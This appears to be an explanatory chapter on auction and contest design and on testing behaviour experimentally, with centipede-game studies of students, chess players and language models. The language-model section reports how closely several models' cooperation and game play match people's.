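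One extra bidder is not enough when there are many units to sell. If 100 buyers each want one of 100 identical units, nobody has to outbid anyone, and an auction without a reserve price brings in nothing. Bulow and Klemperer showed that m extra buyers are always enough for m units. *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Babaioff, Feng and Luo, 2026) explains that all m can be necessary if a few buyers may have extremely high values. If such values are rare enough, a large market with as many units as buyers needs only about 44% more buyers. With half as many units as buyers, about 4% more are enough to get 99.99% of the best possible revenue.

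Extra bidders are also less valuable if taking part is expensive. In later work, Bulow and Klemperer point out that an auction is then inefficient, because several bidders may pay to investigate a company that only one can buy. If the seller instead approaches potential buyers one at a time, the later ones can see the early bids before deciding whether to pay for an investigation. The seller can earn more this way if enough of the savings go into the price buyers offer.

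### How competition goes wrong

The most obvious drawback of a contest is that the losers' effort is wasted. In a lottery contest with two players, each puts in effort worth 0.25 of the prize. With ten players, total effort rises to 0.9 of the prize, but each player puts in only 0.09. If a city holds such a contest to design a single bridge, having ten entrants instead of two gives it a winning design with less work in it, and the nine losers waste effort worth 0.81 of the prize. A contest designer who can use only the winning entry should therefore limit the number of entrants. Comparing the total effort spent on losing entries with the value of the prize can reveal the problem.

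People often waste more than the theory predicts. Roman Sheremeta reviewed 30 contest experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) and found a median effort 72% above the equilibrium level. At that rate, two players would together spend 86% of the prize's value instead of 50%, and four players would together spend more than the prize is worth.

Unequal ability reduces effort on both sides. Suppose effort costs a weak player three times as much as a strong one. In a lottery contest between them, the weak player puts in 0.06 and the strong one 0.19. Against opponents of equal ability, they would put in 0.08 and 0.25. The weak player sees little chance of winning, and the strong one can relax. With two players of each kind and two prizes, pairing players of equal ability raises total effort from 0.5 to 0.67. If the designer cannot pair them this way,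 a handicap helps. Counting each unit of the weak player's effort three times gives both players an even chance and raises their total effort from 0.25 to 0.33. Lazear and Rosen likewise found that handicaps let workers of different ability compete efficiently in one firm, provided that the firm knows each worker's ability. To detect this loss of effort, a designer can check whether the same people do less, or drop out, when they face a much stronger or weaker rival.

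Pay by rank also rewards sabotage. In the example with prizes of $2,500 and $500, a worker gains $10 by producing one more unit or by making a colleague produce one less. Under pay by output, a worker gains nothing by harming a colleague. Workers may sabotage each other by withholding information or refusing to help. Sabotage may also show up as lower output in teams whose members compete for the same prize than in other teams. A smaller gap between the prizes reduces the temptation to sabotage but also the incentive to work, so it may be better to have people compete against colleagues in other offices, whose work they cannot affect.

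Contestants may also agree not to compete. Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants don't communicate or collude, but two workers who both stop trying still earn $1,500 each on average and avoid the effort. Either could break the agreement and win almost for certain, so it is most likely to last among people who meet repeatedly. A firm may suspect collusion if everyone's output falls at once while the prizes stay the same, or if winners seem to take turns. It can protect itself by paying the larger prize only to those who reach a fixed standard, which gives workers the same incentive if the firm sets the standard and the prizes correctly.

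If bidders collude, a reserve price can earn the seller more than an extra bidder, even where the extra bidder would earn more without collusion. Suppose the two buyers of the company agree that only the one with the higher value will bid. Without a reserve, the auction then brings in nothing. With a reserve of $6 million, the seller gets $6 million whenever at least one buyer values the company at that much or more, so the average revenue is $4.5 million.

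## Testing whether players behave as predicted

Before a school replaces its course draft or a government tries a new auction, it can pay some people to play the new game. The test should target the prediction the design depends on most. For example, if the rules rely on a threat that nobody should ever have to carry out, the designer needs to know whether players would carry it out and whether the others expect them to. In the experiments on fines, sellers challenged most lies, but many buyers lied anyway because they underestimated how often sellers would challenge them.

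The experiment's designer also has to decide who takes part, how much money is at stake, and whether people move one at a time or submit a plan in advance. Economists have studied all these choices with the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981 and which is named after a version with 100 moves.

### Take or pass

Two players take turns either taking the larger of two pots of money or passing. Taking ends the game and leaves the smaller pot to the other player. Each pass doubles both pots. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reports the first experiment on this game. The table shows the payoffs in the four-move version and how often each ending occurred.

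| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 36% |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 37% |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | 15% |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | 5% |

At move 4, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, and so takes. The first player can foresee this and takes at move 3, getting $1.60 instead of $0.80. By the same reasoning, the second player takes at move 2 and the first player takes at move 1. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the game ends at once and the players get $0.50 between them, although they would have had $8 if nobody had taken.

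Only 7% of centipede games ended as predicted. EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that 1% did in a six-move version. Of the 138 students who played, one took at every opportunity and nine always passed, according to Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994).

These students were not necessarily bad at reasoning backwards. With these payoffs, a player who cares only about money should pass if the other player has more than a one in seven chance of passing at the next move. At move 3, for instance, a chance of exactly one in seven makes passing worth 6/7 × 0.80 + 1/7 × 6.40 = $1.60, the same as taking. In the experiment, players who reached move 2 passed about 60% of the time, compared with 35% at move 3 and 25% at move 4. Passing was therefore more profitable on average at every move except the last.

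A designer who had trusted the equilibrium would also have overestimated how much pairs would lose through selfish play. In equilibrium, pairs get one sixteenth of the best possible total, but they actually got $2.14 on average, more than a quarter of it.

Higher stakes brought play a little closer to the prediction. When McKelvey and Palfrey raised the payoffs, the share of games that ended immediately rose to 15%. Later games in a session also tended to end sooner, even though each student met a new partner every time. A designer should therefore run some sessions with payoffs close to the real ones, and with enough rounds to see whether behaviour is still changing. The screen layout seems to matter less. Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, found at most subtle effects from a ten-second timer and minimal effects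 from replacing the game tree with a clock.

### Two groups of chess players

Chess players practise thinking several moves ahead, so they should find the game easier to solve than students do. In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play a six-move version at tournaments in Spain. The first player could take $4 and leave $1, or pass in the hope of getting up to $256. Most took the $4 at once, including every Grandmaster, the highest title in chess. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population* (2020), a teaching page by Causal Methods that uses the same data, shows that 22 of 29 International Masters, the next title down, also took the $4 at once. Among students, 7.5% did.

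Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used the same payoffs at two tournaments in the United States and found almost the opposite.

| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended at move 1 | 69% | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters who stopped at move 1 | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| What players knew about the opponent | Another chess player | Anonymous, but probably a chess player |
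| Other games with the same partner | None | Two |

The additional games do not explain the difference. Among the American pairs who played the centipede game first, only 1.9% stopped at once. Players' beliefs about their opponents could matter more. In a laboratory experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, games between students and chess players ended at once ten times as often as games between students. But the Americans probably guessed that they were facing other chess players, and one Grandmaster said he would continue because his opponent was his friend.

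Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating. Before a game, they sometimes agree to a draw or to split their prize money, with 60% going to the winner and 40% to the loser. This may explain why the Americans passed, but not why the Grandmasters in Spain didn't. Both groups may have judged their opponents correctly. In the American study, first players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken. Against opponents who stop as soon as they can, taking the $4 would have been the better choice.

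To measure skill at backward induction separately, Levitt and colleagues used a game called Race to 100, in which players don't have to guess how clever or generous their opponent is. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent can then reach only 91 to 99. To be sure of reaching 90, a player first has to reach 80, and so on back to 10, which the second player can always reach.

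In one version of Race to 100, 57% of pairs had a player who reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. When players could add up to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23, and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved the game from the start. Fifteen players never missed a winning move in either version. Those who moved first in the centipede game had ten chances to stop on the first move, and none did. Overall, the fifteen passed about as often as the players who had shown no skill at Race to 100.

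A designer can't infer from early passing that people misunderstood the rules. A better test measures understanding with a separate task and pays participants for accurately predicting what others will do. The order of the tasks should vary, since playing the centipede game first seemed to make the harder version of Race to 100 more difficult. Two groups of Grandmasters can behave in opposite ways, so the participants should be people who will use the mechanism, recruited in more than one place, and they should know as much about each other as real users would.

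### Moving live or planning ahead

When people play live, an experimenter never sees what they would have done at points the game did not reach. If the first player ends the game at move 1, the experimenter does not learn what the second would have done. This is a serious gap for a designer whose rules rely on threats. The usual remedy is the strategy method, in which participants submit plans in advance and the experimenter works out the result. In theory, this should not change how people play, because the equilibrium is the same.

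Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, tested this with 192 people in California. Each played six different six-move games in three formats:

- In the live format, players chose when their turn came.
- In the complete-plan format, they chose between stopping and continuing at each of their three turns, including turns that their own earlier choices ruled out.
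- In the short format, they picked one of four options, which were to stop at their first, second or third turn, or never.

Games ended at move 3.86 on average in both the live and the complete-plan formats, and at move 4.00 in the short format. The difference is small but statistically significant. Complete plans differed from live play in only one of the six individual games. Because players learn the results of live games, the live format always came last, so some of the differences could be due to the order.

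Hu and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the number of options. Someone who chooses at random stops at their first turn half the time in live play. The chance is the same with the eight complete plans, because four of them involve stopping at the first turn. Only one of the four options in the short format does, so the chance falls to a quarter. Players who expect some others to choose at random therefore have more reason to continue in the short format.

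A designer who needs to see responses at points that play doesn't reach should therefore ask players for a decision at each one. In this experiment, complete plans also produced 60% more decisions than live play. But the format can matter much more in other games. In Li's picking game, the outcome was wrong several times as often with rankings as with live picks. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 29 comparisons between live play and advance plans, which found no difference in 16, a clear difference in four and mixed results in nine. A designer whose real mechanism will run live should run at least part of the test live.

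### Why people pass

McKelvey and Palfrey first attributed their results to concern for others. In their model, players believe there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist who is willing to pass. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early, because the other player may take them for altruists and pass as well. A 10% doubt about player 1 had a similar effect in the stopping game from MIT OpenCourseWare, where play continued past the first move 80% of the time.

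They tested this explanation with Mark Fey in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*. The two pots started equal, and each pass moved money from one to the other without adding any. Stopping at once was therefore both the equilibrium and the fairest outcome, and an altruist had no reason to pass. Yet Engineering & Science reports that more than half of these games went past the first move, though all ended early. Concern for others therefore can't be the whole explanation for passing.

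The prospect of a fair outcome seems to be part of why players do not always stop at once, as the equilibrium predicts. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 326 people play one of two six-move games in which a player could end the game by taking three quarters of a growing pot. If nobody took, both players got nothing in one game and half the pot each in the other. The equilibrium in both games is to take at the first move. The prospect of an even split raised the share of games that reached the end by an estimated 24 percentage points. In a separate task about dividing points, people who had not followed the equilibrium tended to be more generous. Scores on a test of careful reasoning did not predict how people played.

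Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues fitted these results with a model in which players care about the other's payoff 0.1 times as much as their own in the game that ends with nothing, and 0.4 times as much in the game that ends with an even split. But people's concern for others should not quadruple because the last payoff changes. The higher figure probably also reflects an expectation that others will aim for the even split. Some people who cared mainly about their own points in the separate task also kept passing. An even split at the end is therefore useful to a designer who wants players to keep cooperating, even if many of them are selfish.

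Another explanation is that people reason only a few steps into what others will do. In the simplest version, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player does what is best against level 0, a level-2 player does what is best against level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 can see the whole game tree, but each expects the opponent to think one step less. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, a level-0 opponent passes half the time, well above the one-in-seven chance needed to make passing worthwhile, so a level-1 player passes at every move but the last. A level-2 first player expects the opponent to take at move 4 and so takes at move 3. A level-3 second player takes at move 2, and only a level-4 first player takes at move 1. Designers should count how many of these steps a mechanism requires, and prefer one that works when players take only one or two.

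Noisy choice, as in a quantal response equilibrium, gives a similar result without assuming that anyone's reasoning is limited. If second players pass by mistake at move 4 more than one time in seven, passing at move 3 becomes worthwhile, which makes passing at move 2 more attractive. Engineering & Science reports that this model fitted both the games with growing pots and those with a constant total. A designer can calculate how often players can make mistakes before others have reason to change their behaviour, and then lower the payoff to players who make the most harmful mistakes, so that they make them less often.

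Hu and colleagues compared how well these last two explanations fit their data. Numbers closer to zero mean a better fit, and numbers are comparable only within the same column.

| Model | Live | Short format | Complete plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited depth of reasoning | −1,009 | −1,311 | −1,939 |
| Noisy choice | −975 | −1,194 | −1,789 |
| Both combined | −920 | −1,166 | −1,786 |

In their model of limited depth, unlike the one above, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. Noise alone fits better than limited depth alone in every format. Combining them improves the fit further, except with complete plans, where noise alone does about as well. Adding noise to limited depth also raises the estimated average level of reasoning from 1.25 to 4.0. A published average is therefore a guide to how many steps players can manage only if the designer also uses the model it came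 from. The comparison left out concern for others, so it doesn't show how that ranks against noise and limited depth.

People may also underestimate how much another player's move reveals about that player's private information. Cursed sequential equilibrium, which Fong, Lin and Palfrey published in 2025, models such players and assumes they know how others behave on average. In the ordinary centipede game everyone knows the payoffs, so no player has private information, and the model still predicts that players stop at once.

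This neglect makes games shorter in the stopping game where player 1 has a 10% chance of being the unusual type. Suppose player 2 learns nothing from seeing player 1 continue. Player 2 still thinks there is a 10% chance of facing the unusual type, expects 2.2 from continuing and 2 from stopping, and so continues. An ordinary player 1 would then get 3 by continuing and 4 by stopping, and so stops at once. The game goes past the first move 10% of the time instead of 80%, so neglect cannot explain why people continue. Neglect is a bigger concern for rules under which players are supposed to learn from each other's bids or challenges. If a test shows that they don't learn this way, the designer can publish the information directly.

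### Language models in place of people

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would be cheap and fast substitutes for human participants if they behaved like people. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the two games that the 326 people had played. They switched off each model's step-by-step reasoning mode, described each decision to it, and recorded the probability it assigned to taking.

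GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always took at most moves. GPT-5.4 always took from the third move on. GPT-5.1, released less than six months earlier, always passed in the game with the even split, and in the other game became likely to take only in the second half. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B were less likely to take at the fourth move than at others. Most models played the two games similarly, whereas the even split had made a large difference to how people played. The eighth model tested was Qwen3.5-27B.

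On average, the models' probabilities of taking differed from people's by 32 percentage points in the game that ends with nothing and by 46 in the other. The researchers then told the models how individual participants had divided points in the separate task, asked them to play accordingly, and averaged the results. This reduced the gaps to 24 and 28 points. Still, in the game that ends with nothing, tossing a coin at each move would have matched people better than six of the eight models did.

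Qwen3.5-27B matched people's behaviour best in one game and GPT-5.4 Mini in the other, both with a gap of about 10 points. But GPT-5.4 Mini had a success rate below 23% on a test of whether it understood the rules, so its good match is weak evidence that it would predict people's behaviour in a new game.

Results also depend heavily on the language model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always better in a single round, so if the players know there are ten rounds, backward induction predicts that they will defect in all of them.

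| Developer | Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Two Claude Haiku models | 39.3% and 39.8% |
| Anthropic | Four larger Claude models | 69.0% to 71.5% |

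People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a single round. Affonso concludes that a model's developer is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation. But cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than the small GPT-5 models. Newer models have since appeared, so these rates matter less than how quickly they can change.

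The models differed most in the last round, when players can no longer punish a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. In similar experiments, 10 to 20% of people cooperate in the last round.

It is less clear whether models can randomise. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability, and Affonso reports that models come close to this. But a player who strictly alternates also chooses each side half the time, and an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round. In the centipede games, the models' choices were much more predictable than people's.

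A thousand runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a thousand people, because people differ from each other in ways that the runs do not. Saponara, Abels and colleagues consider models that are given no added information about people unsuitable even for pilot studies in this setting. Models may still help a designer find loopholes, because a single profitable trick exposes a flaw, whatever share of people would use it. To estimate that share, the designer has to test people.

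If the real players will be software, the designer should test the exact version that will play and retest after every update. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have cut cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 50.3% to 6.3%. Rules that do not depend on goodwill are safer. For example, Affonso found that models come close to honest bidding in second-price auctions, where people often make large mistakes, so sealed bids may suit software better than people. Where cooperation depends on the threat of later punishment, the designer can keep the last round secret or hold a deposit until the end, so that a model like Gemini 3 Pro can still lose something by defecting in round 10.

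Identical software is also a problem when players need to make different choices. If two copies of a predictable model choose between the fast and the slow service provider, both may pick the fast one every time. Their total is then 6, less than the average of 7.2 for people who randomise. The designer can avoid this by assigning each copy a different provider.
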